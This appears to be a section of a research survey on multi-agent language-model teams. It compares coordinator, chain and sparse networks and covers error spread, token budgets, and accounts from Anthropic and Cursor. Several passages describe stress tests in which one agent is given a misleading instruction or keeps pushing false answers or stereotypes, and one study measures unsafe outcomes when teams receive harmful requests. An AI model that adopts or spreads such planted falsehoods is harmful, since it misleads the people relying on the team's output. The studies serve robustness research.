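Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026), in *COOP²*, compared a coordinator with a chain using GPT-5.4, its smaller version GPT-5.4-mini, and Llama-4-Scout. They recorded a common kind of natural error, trying to do something before its prerequisites are in place, and planted none of their own. The agents collect wood, stone, coal, iron and diamonds in a simulated world. Better materials earn higher scores but need better tools and more agents working together. Each run ends when its steps or its time run out, so talking leaves less time for collecting.

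In the coordinated teams, a leader sends directions to all the others, waits for their replies and then settles its plan. In what Yang and colleagues call a chain, agents speak in a fixed order and everyone hears every message, much like a fully connected team that takes turns. A third group exchanges no messages. The table gives averages over five runs. The prerequisite column shows how far agents fell short of the requirements when they tried to collect something, from 0 (nothing missing) to 1.

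| Model and team size | Score: no messages / leader / taking turns | Missing prerequisites: no messages / leader / taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, 3 agents | 147 / 39 / 29 | 0.23 / 0.57 / 0.44 |
| Llama-4-Scout, 3 agents | 30 / 24 / 18 | 0.24 / 0.25 / 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4, 3 agents | 809 / 267 / 182 | 0.24 / 0.11 / 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 6 agents | 87 / 142 / 27 | 0.38 / 0.25 / 0.38 |
| Llama-4-Scout, 6 agents | 33 / 51 / 20 | 0.30 / 0.16 / 0.05 |
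| GPT-5.4, 6 agents | 691 / 230 / 35 | 0.17 / 0.06 / 0.00 |

Teams with a leader outscored teams that took turns in all six settings. Much of that advantage came from speed. Six GPT-5.4 agents with a leader completed 46 steps on average before time ran out, while six that took turns completed 21. Per step, teams with a leader scored higher in only three of the six settings. They also made more attempts with missing prerequisites than turn-taking teams in five of the six, so teams with a leader did not generally make fewer errors.

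The turn-taking teams may have had low error rates because they kept collecting materials, such as wood, that they already had the tools for. Yang and colleagues observed that later speakers tended to follow earlier ones and were slow to move on to new or more valuable materials. Compared with having agents exchange no messages, adding a leader lowered the rate of missing prerequisites in four settings, made almost no difference in one and more than doubled it in another. In that last setting, which used three GPT-5.4-mini agents, leaders could assign tasks that the workers had no tools for, and the workers tried them anyway.

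Three GPT-5.4 agents that did not communicate scored three times as much as the same agents with a leader. The results vary widely between runs (the score of 809 has a standard deviation of 406), but the difference is large. Yang and colleagues suggest that the strongest model's plans were already sound, so coordination took time and helped little. They also developed a remedy that does not depend on rank, in which a program estimates before each step whether the agents' combined plans can work and, if not, brings the agents concerned together to revise them. In one run with a leader, the program first intervened when the agents kept gathering basic materials although they had enough to make tools. The agents changed their plans and later reached stone and coal.

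### What builders report

People who build working systems have also moved toward coordinated teams. Their accounts come from experience rather than controlled comparisons, since they changed prompts, models and tools along with the team structure. Most of them also work for companies that sell agents.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search, gives parts of it to subagents working in parallel, and combines their findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system did 90.2% better on an internal test than Opus 4 alone. When asked for the board members of all information-technology companies in the S&P 500, the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed. Anthropic compared the system with a single agent, not a flat team, so the figure does not isolate the value of a coordinator.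 Multi-agent systems also use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about 4 times for single agents. On a separate test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

The same account describes errors that the lead agent did not prevent. Human testers noticed that early versions chose websites stuffed with search terms over academic papers. Every subagent did this, so comparing their findings would not have exposed the problem. The lead agent could also cause errors by giving vague instructions. When asked to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's research on current supply chains. Anthropic now recommends that subagents save certain results, such as code and reports, directly to files and send the lead agent only a reference,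 because details get lost when everything passes through it.

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, started with a flat team, as Lin described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). Agents of equal status claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock to keep two agents from taking the same one. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them got about as much done as two or three. A version without locks fixed this, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the project kept changing without making progress. The developers then separated planners, which create tasks, from workers, which carry them out without talking to one another, and added a judge that decided after each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of workers wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Willison (2026),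 in a note of the same title, likened this design to the subagents in Anthropic's coding tool.

Lin gives waiting times, timidity and lack of ownership as reasons for the change, but not the need to catch errors. The developers did build an integrator agent to control quality and resolve conflicts, but they removed it because the work of hundreds of agents was held up waiting for it. A few weeks later, Lin reported in *Towards self-driving codebases* that they had removed the judge too. When they required every change to be free of errors, a single typo could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. They decided to tolerate a small, steady rate of errors that other agents would soon fix, and suggested a clean-up before release. The resulting hierarchy is deeper than the first, since planners can appoint subplanners, and workers report their concerns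 to the planner that set the task. However, no central agent has to approve the work before it enters the shared code.

*Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) reports that Cursor presented a new version of its agent swarm on July 20, 2026. The old and new versions both had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that the new version scored 73% to 85% on a hidden test suite after four hours, against 11% to 77% for the old one, and later reached 100% with every choice of models. With the model Grok 4.5, the old version produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits and the new one fewer than 1,000. Cursor had to pause that old run before the end of its second hour. Both versions have planners and workers, so hierarchy alone did not prevent the conflicts. Two planners could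 build the same thing in different places without knowing it. In the new version, agents record decisions in shared documents, the compiler checks the code's references to them, and a neutral agent settles conflicting edits.

Another project in 2026 had every change reviewed before it was accepted. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into another programming language. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, 64 agents translated 535,496 lines in about two days, and each change went through two reviews. The agents were not allowed to run slow commands such as the build tool, and about 1,600 compiler errors remained after the translation. Anthropic reports that the program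 passed all its existing tests before the developers adopted it, but that nineteen things that used to work turned out to be broken afterwards. We can't judge how much the reviews helped from these numbers, because they don't include the errors the reviewers caught.

Cursor's developers tried giving reviewers different information. One reviewer saw the full record of the worker's session, another only the finished work, and a third only the code base. The Decoder reports that none of them caught everything, but together they were more reliable because they tended to miss different things.

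## The case for sparse communication: fewer links give an error fewer paths

A coordinator can catch an error only after reading it, and if the workers also talk to each other, several may have used the error by then. Sparse communication is meant to keep an error from reaching most of the team. It also uses fewer tokens, because agents read fewer messages. But corrections travel along the same links as errors, so removing a link to stop a misread figure from spreading may also block the message that would have corrected it.

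### Removing links one at a time

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured both effects in teams of six GPT-3.5 agents. The agents had different roles but all answered the same multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. They spoke in a fixed order and sent messages only forward, so the fully connected team had 15 one-way links and the chain had five. Shen and colleagues removed links at random from the fully connected team until only a chain remained. For each arrangement, they collected 500 questions that the team had answered correctly, rewrote one agent's instructions so that it gave a wrong answer, and recorded whether the team's final answer became wrong.

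They combined the results for the six agents into an index,

index = (1/N) Σ fᵢ / √dᵢ,

where N is the number of agents, fᵢ is 1 if agent i's error flips the final answer and 0 if it doesn't, and dᵢ is the number of links that agent i has. Dividing by √dᵢ keeps well-connected agents from dominating the result. The index was highest in the fully connected team and fell by up to 19% in the chain.

The number of flips probably fell by much more than 19%. In a fully connected team of six, every agent has five links, so each flip counts for 0.45 in the index. In a chain, a flip counts for 1 at either end and 0.71 elsewhere, an average of 0.80. If errors flipped the answer equally often in both teams, the chain's index would be 80% higher. It was 19% lower, so errors must have flipped the chain's answers less than half as often, assuming an error did about as much damage from every position.

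For the companion test, Shen and colleagues took 500 questions that the team had answered wrongly, gave one agent the right answer and counted the answers that changed from wrong to right. This time they started from the chain and added links. The index was lowest in the chain and 10.5% higher in the fully connected team. Without the weighting, and on the same assumption about positions, one agent with the right answer was about twice as likely to correct the fully connected team as the chain. Removing links therefore reduces the influence of any one agent, whether that agent is right or wrong.

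Accuracy without any interference was highest at intermediate densities, so Shen and colleagues recommend moderate sparsity. Ideally, they argue, accurate agents should have many links and error-prone agents few, which requires predicting which agents will be right about a given question. Their system tries to do this with two small neural networks, one imitating how messages spread in a chain and the other how they spread in a fully connected team. It then creates new links for each question. With GPT-4o agents, it averaged 91.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 90.0% for the best earlier method of this kind. Two other methods for learning which links to keep, one of them by Zhang and colleagues, balanced the two effects no better than random networks of medium density.

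The accuracy figures support sparse teams, but not in every comparison. On 1,000 MMLU questions with GPT-3.5, chains scored 63.3% with five agents and 65.1% with nine, while fully connected teams scored 61.8% and 62.7%. The fully connected team of nine also cost twice as much to run. With GPT-4o on the six benchmarks, random networks averaged 85.3%, chains 84.5% and fully connected teams 82.2%. But the best fixed design in that comparison, at 87.5%, was a debate in which every agent reads all the answers from the previous round. Debaters write their first answer before seeing anyone else's, whereas most agents in the other teams read a colleague's answer first. The order in which agents read and write may matter as much as the number of links.

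In the same paper, Shen and colleagues put a misleading instruction into one agent of a GPT-4o team, and chains and trees lost up to 11.8% of their performance. They describe both arrangements as fragile, which is hard to reconcile with their first result. The second test used a stronger model and a summarizer agent that wrote the final answer, and it measured accuracy instead of weighted flips. Huang and colleagues also found chains the most fragile arrangement. Whether a chain is fragile depends on what later agents do with the errors they receive.

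### Debating with fewer neighbors

In *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, Li, Du and colleagues at Google (2024) varied how many of the other agents each debater could read. Six agents debated in the usual way, except that each read only its neighbors' answers, and they voted at the end. Each agent had five neighbors in the densest network and two in the sparsest, a ring. Most of the random variation in such experiments comes from the first answers, so the researchers generated those once and reused them for all four networks. They used GPT-3.5 for the first two benchmarks in the table and GPT-4o for the third, with 100 questions in each.

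| Neighbors per agent (density) | Algebra | Word problems | Math with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without debate | 60.0% | 80.0% | 53.0% |
| 5 (100%) | 64.0% | 84.5% | 58.2% |
| 4 (80%) | 67.5% | 83.5% | 57.8% |
| 3 (60%) | 63.0% | 86.5% | 55.4% |
| 2 (40%) | 66.0% | 84.5% | 59.4% |

The ring used 33% to 44% fewer input tokens than the fully connected team. Li and colleagues also had agents predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, with GPT-3.5 and with Mistral 7B. In all seven comparisons, the ring matched the fully connected team or beat it by at most two points. Accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with density. Teams with three neighbors per agent came last among the four networks in five of the seven comparisons, although Shen and colleagues favor this kind of moderate sparsity. With 100 questions and error margins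 of one or two points, much of the variation in accuracy is probably chance, so the saving in tokens is the firmest result.

To find out why a ring could perform as well as more densely connected teams, Li and colleagues gave a single agent three word problems, each with two to five answers presented as coming from other agents, and varied how many of those answers were correct. Seeing more answers made the agent more likely to be right when most of them were correct, but misled it more often when most were wrong. Additional links thus strengthen whichever answer most of the team already holds, which helps on easy questions and hurts on hard ones. A majority vote has a similar effect, except that here the agents change their answers before voting.

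Giving a stronger agent more links can make a team more accurate. Li and colleagues built a team from five copies of Mistral 7B and one GPT-3.5 agent, which was the stronger model on the harmlessness task. Accuracy was 67.0% when the stronger agent had five links and 65.8% when it had one, compared with 64.0% for a vote without debate. With five links, it reached all the weaker agents in one round, whereas with one link its answer had to pass through a weaker agent first and lost information on the way. This fits the advice to connect accurate agents densely, but the researchers knew which agent was stronger before they designed the network.

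Zhang and colleagues removed links at random from a fully connected team of four GPT-3.5 agents. Performance on MMLU rose by up to 2.83% when they removed 10% to 30% of the links, which amounts to one or two of the six links within a round. They concluded that many messages in such teams are redundant, and developed a program that learns which ones to drop.

Later work suggests that choosing which agents communicate matters less than choosing when to end the debate. In Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, eight GPT-4o-mini agents debated for 14 rounds, and each read two others per round. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 76.3% in a fixed ring and 76.9% when the two were redrawn at random each round. A version of the method by Zhang and colleagues, adapted to learn which two others each agent should read, scored 76.3%. Stopping the random version after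 the third round used 78% fewer tokens and gave 77.3%. These differences in accuracy are too small to rank the methods.

Li and colleagues suggested that sparse teams do well partly because they take longer to agree and so debate more thoroughly. Wang and colleagues found that the extra rounds helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. When they ran the newer GPT-5.6 Luna on three of the benchmarks, its accuracy on hard science questions fell from 58.7% after the third round to 54.7% after the fourteenth round of the same debates. Its accuracy also fell on the other two benchmarks. GPT-4.1, however, gained almost five points on word problems between the third round and the last. Every agent in these experiments read exactly two others, so the results don't show whether reading two is better than reading seven.

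### One agent that keeps insisting

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when one agent keeps arguing for false answers. That agent worked with five sound agents, all GPT-4o-mini, in five different networks. The agents answered alone in the first round and exchanged answers in the next nine. The table gives the sound agents' average accuracy in the first and last rounds.

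| Network of six | Links | Neighbors of the faulty agent | Facts | Common sense | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 1 | 93.5 → 84.2 | 64.9 → 65.4 | 86.6 → 83.7 |
| Cycle | 6 | 2 | 93.9 → 78.2 | 63.9 → 61.4 | 87.1 → 83.9 |
| Binary tree | 5 | 2 | 93.9 → 75.0 | 63.2 → 57.5 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
| "Star" | 10 | 5 | 95.0 → 66.8 | 64.1 → 53.5 | 86.7 → 84.8 |
| Fully connected | 15 | 5 | 94.1 → 80.4 | 63.6 → 58.3 | 87.1 → 85.8 |

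Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected networks are more vulnerable, but density alone cannot explain their results. The chain did best on facts and common sense, and the star did worst. The fully connected team, which had the most links, came second on facts, third on common sense and first on math.

The position of the faulty agent explains more of it. Yu and colleagues' network statistics imply that this agent sat at the end of the chain, where it had one neighbor, and at the center of the star. They also imply that the star's outer agents were linked in a ring as well as to the center, which is why the star has ten links instead of five, and that it was therefore not a centralized team in the usual sense. Moving the faulty agent to the middle of the chain would have given it two neighbors without changing the density.

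The faulty agent had five neighbors in both the star and the fully connected team, yet accuracy on facts fell 28 points in the star and 14 in the fully connected team. Alongside the faulty agent, each sound agent read two sound colleagues in the star and four in the fully connected team. The extra links probably helped by giving each agent more correct messages to weigh against the false one. Adding agents to the star did not make it safer, possibly because each agent in the ring still read only the center and two neighbors. With one faulty agent at the center, accuracy on facts fell from 74.9% with seven sound agents to 71.1% with nine.

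This protection depends on most of the messages being correct. On math, the fully connected team's accuracy fell from 89% with no faulty agent to 44% with five. Yu and colleagues tried six numbers of faulty agents, and chains had the highest accuracy at five of them. The kind of claim also matters. With one faulty agent, all five networks ended within three points of each other on math, perhaps because agents can recalculate an answer but have to recall a fact. When the faulty agent defended stereotypes, the others almost never agreed, and the links carried their corrections back to it. Its own accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8% in the fully connected team but never got above 10.9% in the tree.

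The choice of model can matter more than the choice of network. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) reports how often teams with different networks produced unsafe outcomes when they received harmful requests, which is a different problem from one agent's mistake. With Qwen3-VL, the star had the highest rate, 37%, compared with 20% to 21% for the chain and the fully connected team. With Llama 70B, the fully connected team had the highest rate, 36%, and the others ranged from 26% to 35%. With GPT-5.4, the rate was at most 3% in any network.

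### When an error dies out by itself

The experiments so far compare particular networks, whereas Niu and colleagues derived a general condition for an error to spread, using mathematics that epidemiologists developed for infections. They follow one false claim, such as the revenue figure of 840, and put each agent into one of four states. An agent is susceptible if it has not received the claim and has no correction at hand, exposed when it receives the claim, and infectious once it has adopted it. It is corrected once it has explicitly rejected the claim, for as long as it retains the evidence against it.

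An exposed agent can adopt the claim or reject it before passing it on. An infectious agent can later correct itself, and a corrected agent can become susceptible again if it loses the correction, perhaps because an old message has dropped out of its memory. A susceptible agent may also check the figure unprompted and move directly to the corrected state. These states depend only on what the agents write, so an observer can assign them from the record.

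Three quantities determine whether the claim spreads. Susceptibility (q) is the probability that an exposed agent adopts the claim rather than rejecting it, multiplied by the share of agents that have no correction at the start. Exposure per link (τ) is how much an infectious agent exposes one neighbor before the agent is corrected. The spectral radius of the network (ρ) measures how quickly the number of paths through the network grows with path length.

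The spectral radius is easiest to see by repeated addition. Suppose every agent starts with the number 1, and at each step its new number is the sum of its neighbors' current numbers. In a cycle, each agent has two neighbors, so the numbers double at every step and the spectral radius is 2. In a fully connected team of six, the numbers grow fivefold at every step, so it is 5. In a six-agent star whose links run both ways, the center has 5 after the first step and each of the five workers still has 1. After the second step, everyone has 5. The numbers grow fivefold every two steps, so the spectral radius is √5, or about 2.24.

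A claim introduced by one agent tends to die out if

q · τ · ρ < 1,

and to spread if the product is greater than 1. The product has the same role as the reproduction number of a disease, the average number of people whom one sick person infects in a population that has not met the disease.

| Two-way network of six | Links | Spectral radius | Claim dies out if q · τ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 1.80 | 0.55 |
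| Cycle | 6 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Star | 5 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| Fully connected | 15 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

The star has fewer links than the cycle but a higher spectral radius, because every worker's claim goes to a center that can pass it on to all the others. The chain has as many links as the star but the lowest spectral radius of the four. An error can therefore take hold more easily in one team than in another with the same density.

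The condition concerns teams whose agents talk back and forth. If messages only move forward, every path ends at the last agent, so the spectral radius is 0 and the product is below 1 however many links the team has. An error can still travel from the first agent to the last and end up in the final report. Messages only moved forward in the teams of Shen and colleagues, so the condition does not explain why their fully connected team was more sensitive to errors than their chain.

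### Enough links to be right, few enough to contain errors

Niu and colleagues also require each agent to have enough neighbors to reach a target accuracy, because if errors were the only concern, the safest team would have no links. Each agent forms its own answer, reads those of its neighbors and takes the majority, so the formula for majority votes gives the number of neighbors it needs, k. If every agent has at least k links, the spectral radius is also at least k, because it can never be smaller than the average number of links per agent. The product in the condition is then at least q · τ · k.

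This leads to their central theorem. If q · τ · k is 1 or more, no network of that size can meet both requirements, whatever the arrangement of its links. If the product is below 1, a network in which every agent has exactly k links meets both, provided that such a network exists, and no reliable network has a lower tendency to spread errors. When all agents have the same number of links, a network meets both requirements if that number is at least k and less than 1/(q · τ).

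In their worked example, a team of 32 agents wants to reach 90% accuracy, and each agent alone is right 65% of the time. That takes 17 independent votes, an agent's own and those of at least 16 neighbors. Exposure per link is 0.12. The highest susceptibility at which a suitable network can exist is therefore just under

1 / (0.12 × 16) ≈ 0.52.

If one exposed agent in six adopts the claim, the product stays below 1 even in a fully connected team, so only the reliability requirement matters. If one in three adopts it, a network meets both requirements when every agent has between 16 and 24 links. If two in three adopt it, even the 16 links needed for reliability give a product of 1.28, so no network is both reliable and safe.

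Sixteen links per agent is 52% of the possible links in a team of 32. This is far denser than a ring or a chain, so the example supports intermediate density more than sparse teams in general. The example also depends heavily on the numbers that Niu and colleagues chose. If individual accuracy were 70% instead of 65%, nine votes would be enough, so each agent would need only eight links. The product would then stay below 1 even if every exposed agent adopted the claim, and the two requirements would no longer conflict.

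Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. With a correlation of 0.1 between the agents' errors, the effective number of voters could never exceed ten, so the team could not reach the 17 independent votes in the example. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors, conformity and limited attention could change the reliability curve.

The value of 1 is not a sharp boundary in a finite team, because chance strongly affects whether an error spreads. Niu and colleagues simulated 21,000 runs with 32 agents and counted an outbreak when at least seven agents adopted the claim. With a susceptibility of one third and 16 links per agent, the product was 0.64 and outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs. With 30 links, the product was 1.20 and the formula predicted growth, but outbreaks still occurred in only 19.6% of runs. At a susceptibility of two thirds, going from 16 links to 30 raised the outbreak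 rate from 26.6% to 58.4%. The runs simulated only the spread of the claim. No team solved a task, and the teams' reliability was calculated from the formula.

### If influence has to be shared

The argument against dense teams assumes that each new link adds exposure without weakening the others. Suppose instead that every sender has a fixed total influence, b, which it divides equally among its recipients. An agent with two recipients gives each of them half, and one with five gives each a fifth. Niu and colleagues prove that the condition then becomes

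q · b < 1,

which contains neither the density nor the spectral radius. Twice as many links carry half as much influence each, and the two effects cancel.

The proof uses the table of who influences whom. If every agent has at least one recipient and each sender's shares add up to 1, the table's largest growth factor is exactly 1 for any network. The same algebra works if each reader divides a fixed amount of attention among the messages it receives. That version seems closer to how language models work, since a sender can give five colleagues the same message without weakening it, but a reader with five messages may give each one less weight than it would give a single message. It would also fit the results of Yu and colleagues, whose fully connected team resisted a persistent faulty agent better than their star-shaped team did.

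Density can still affect how far an error spreads once it has started, because the theorem covers only the first stage, when almost no agents have adopted the claim. In the simulations with fixed sender influence, the product was 1.2 for every network at a susceptibility of two thirds, but outbreaks occurred in 15.8% to 28.2% of runs, depending on the number of links.

Whether a dense team is dangerous therefore depends on whether a false message influences an agent less when the agent also sees more messages from others.

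### A test that followed the rules

Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with xAI's model Grok 4.3. Six agents answered 36 questions about invented facts, each with two possible answers. Every agent had a private source that pointed to the right answer, with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. One agent began with the false answer. Its neighbors received this answer as a report with a stated reliability of 0.80, and each then chose one of the two answers or said it was unsure. Agents that adopted the false answer passed it on to their own neighbors, and each agent decided only once. The researchers followed the spread to its end for 12 questions and stopped after the first step for the rest.

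| Links per agent | Neighbors who adopted the error at the first step | Share of exposed neighbors who adopted it | Share of the other five agents reached in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (cycle) | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 (fully connected) | 1.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

More links led to more adoptions at the first step only because more neighbors were exposed. Each exposed neighbor's chance of adopting the error stayed at one third. The design of the experiment guaranteed this constant rate, so it does not directly support the version of the theory in which links do not weaken each other. In all 420 decisions, the model only compared the two stated reliabilities. It adopted the report when its own source had a reliability of 0.74 or 0.78, answered that it was unsure at 0.80, and kept its own answer at 0.82 or more.

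Two of the six agents had a source weaker than the report, and the researchers rotated the sources so that each agent had each source equally often. A third of the exposed neighbors therefore had to adopt the error, so the first-step results could be predicted by dividing the number of links by three. The levelling-off in the last column also follows from the design, because the teams with four and five links reached every agent that could be persuaded. Only one other agent could adopt the error when an agent with a weak source started it, and two could otherwise, which averages to a third of the other five.

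Niu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether the model follows instructions, not how readily it picks up errors that arise naturally. An agent that reads the figure 840 in a colleague's draft gets no reliability score with it. The agent has to judge a fluent sentence, perhaps after two other colleagues have repeated the figure or three have written 480 instead. In the three word problems that Li and colleagues used, an agent's chance of error did change with how many answers it read and what share of them were false.

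## The case for small teams: where adding agents stops helping

Agents use computation to write and read messages, even when the messages are correct, so a team with a fixed amount of computation has less left for the task itself. An additional agent can make another attempt or take over part of the work, but it also adds messages, uses some of the computation, and sees only part of what a single agent would see. Supporters of small teams argue that these drawbacks soon outweigh the benefits. Some developers would rather not build teams at all. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, published an article titled *Don't build multi-agents* in 2025.

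*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) contains a simple formula for the cost of a chain. If each agent uses x tokens for its own work and each of the L handoffs carries a message of m tokens, the chain costs about

(L + 1) · x + 2 · m · L.

Message length is multiplied by 2 because the sender writes each message and the recipient reads it. If the five agents who write the financial report each use 2,000 tokens for their own work and send four 500-token messages between them, the report uses 14,000 tokens, including 4,000 for messages. Longer messages preserve more detail, but if they double in length and the total stays the same, each agent has only 1,200 tokens left for its own work.

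Debates in fully connected teams become expensive much faster. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many independent answers a team could have bought for the price of its debate. With K agents and T rounds, in which everyone reads everyone else's latest answer, the number is

K · T + (T − 1) · K · (K − 1) · r,

where r is the share of an answer's total tokens that the model writes rather than reads. If r is one half, a two-round debate costs as much as 9 independent answers with three agents, 20 with five and 65 with ten. Doubling the team from five to ten more than triples the price.

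### The same tasks with one agent and with several

Kim and colleagues made the broadest comparison of single agents and teams. The current version of their study covers 260 configurations, each combining a benchmark, a model and one of five arrangements: a single agent, an independent team, a centralized team, a fully connected team, or a hybrid of the last two. They used six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each team had three workers, and every arrangement used the same prompts and tools. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

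The budgets were less equal than the word "matched" suggests. Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for all arrangements, but they allowed a single agent ten steps, while the three workers in a centralized team could take a total of nine steps in each of five rounds. Centralized teams took 27.7 turns on average and single agents took 7.2. Their overall success rates were about equal (46.3% and 46.6%), but single agents had three times as many successes per token, which implies that centralized teams used about three times as many tokens. The comparison therefore probably favors teams, so their losses are stronger evidence than their gains.

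The table shows how much better or worse three kinds of team did than a single agent. The changes are relative, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% appears as an 80.8% increase.

| Task (benchmark) | Single agent's score | Independent | Centralized | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6.5% |
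| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (Plancraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |
| Office work (Workbench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |

Records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. In one Plancraft task, an agent has to make a diorite wall. A single agent takes three turns to look up the recipe, which calls for six pieces of diorite in two rows of three, move the diorite onto the crafting grid and craft the wall. A centralized team splits the task among three workers, but only the third has a necessary job. The first researches the recipe, although looking it up takes no time, the second checks the inventory, which everyone can already see, and the third crafts the wall. Even hybrid teams, which did better on Plancraft than any other kind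 of team, scored 39.1% lower than single agents.

Financial questions divide up much more naturally. A single agent asked about a merger searches the news, then the company's filings, then follows one lead after another without covering any in depth. In a centralized team, one worker covers news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effects on the business, and the coordinator combines their findings. Independent teams also gained 57% on these tasks, although a program only joined their outputs together without comparing them. Much of the benefit therefore came from searching in parallel, which required no messages between workers.

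Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. Without the financial analysis benchmark, which has 50 questions, it would be about −15%.

The Plancraft losses reflect how those teams divided the work more than how many agents they had. A sensible coordinator would have given the whole job to one worker. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the prompts identical and did not tune them to each model, so better instructions might have prevented some of the losses.

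It is hard to tell in advance which tasks suit a team. Kim and colleagues rate each task's complexity from 0 to 1 and conclude that teams stop being worthwhile at about 0.40. But the scale barely separates the teams' best result, on financial analysis (0.407), from their worst, on Plancraft (0.419). The rating also partly reflects how badly teams did on the task, so using it to predict their performance is circular. Kim and colleagues also conclude that coordination suffers when a task involves many tools. But on Workbench, which has 16 tools, most teams did about as well as a single agent. Teams did poorly on Terminal-Bench, which has only two, and there the paper gives the opposite explanation, that a coordinator is hardly worth having with so few tools.

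### Three agents or seven

Kim and colleagues ran two Google models in teams of 3, 5, 7 and 9 and compared them with a single agent. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the weaker model when working alone, did best with seven agents and got worse with nine. Fully connected teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size, and its centralized teams gained little beyond five agents. This fits the idea that weaker models benefit more from teammates, but two models from one company are too few to establish a general limit on team size.

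They also fitted a formula for the total number of turns that a team of n agents takes:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

For three agents, the number of turns is 2.72 × 3.5^1.724, or about 23.6. Doubling the size of a large team multiplies its turns by about 3.3. The last column of the table shows the average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens divided by the number of turns.

| Agents | Turns in total | Turns per agent | Reasoning tokens per turn |
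|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23.6 | 7.9 | 204 |
| 6 | 68.6 | 11.4 | 70 |
| 7 | 87.7 | 12.5 | 55 |
| 10 | 156.7 | 15.7 | 31 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too few tokens to reason with. With ten agents, each turn would have room for a sentence or two. But Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, which is hard to reconcile with that limit. A team could hardly do its best work on 55 tokens per turn, so the larger teams probably took fewer turns than the formula predicts or used more tokens than the average budget. Less reasoning per agent also doesn't always mean worse results, since a fourth agent can find something new even if all four search less thoroughly. The peak at seven deserves more weight than the limit of three or four because it was measured, while the limit comes from a formula.

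The formula also averages over very different teams. With three workers, independent teams took 11.4 turns, fully connected teams 26.1 and hybrid teams 44.3, so a developer can't predict the number of turns well from the number of agents alone. Judging by their turns and messages per turn, centralized, fully connected and hybrid teams all exchanged about eleven messages per task, so extra messages don't explain why hybrid teams took more turns.

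### A threshold at 45%

Kim and colleagues also offer a rule for deciding whether to use a team: once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a set of tasks, additional agents stop paying. They derive it from a regression, an equation fitted to all 260 configurations that estimates the success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. Two terms determine the threshold:

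0.040 · A − 0.236 · A · S.

A stands for the number of agents on a logarithmic scale and S for the single agent's score, both expressed as a distance from the average in standard deviations. A larger A raises the estimate as long as 0.236 · S is less than 0.040, so the break-even point is

S = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17.

Kim and colleagues convert the value of 0.17 to a score of about 45%. This is puzzling because 0.17 should be above the average, and single agents averaged 46.6%.

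The larger problem is that the 0.040 coefficient is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the other coefficient is exactly right, the break-even point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. If one standard deviation is 20 percentage points, for example, that range is about 40% to 60%. The regression also includes no team with more than four agents, so the threshold concerns whether to use a small team and has little bearing on whether to enlarge one.

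The other coefficient, −0.236, has a p-value of 0.004 if all 260 configurations are treated as independent. But they come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. Allowing for this with cluster-robust standard errors raises the p-value to 0.105. Kim and colleagues still call the threshold their most robust finding and cite p-values of 0.004 and 0.018 after two kinds of correction. Those values belong to the coefficient for the single agent's score, which shows only that success rates are higher where a single agent does well, not that additional agents stop helping there.

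The full regression explains 37% of the variation among configurations held back for testing. A version with only ability, tools and agents explains 36%, so the measures of coordination add almost no explanatory power. In a January 2026 summary of an earlier version of the study, which covered four benchmarks and 180 configurations, Kim and colleagues gave a figure of 51%.

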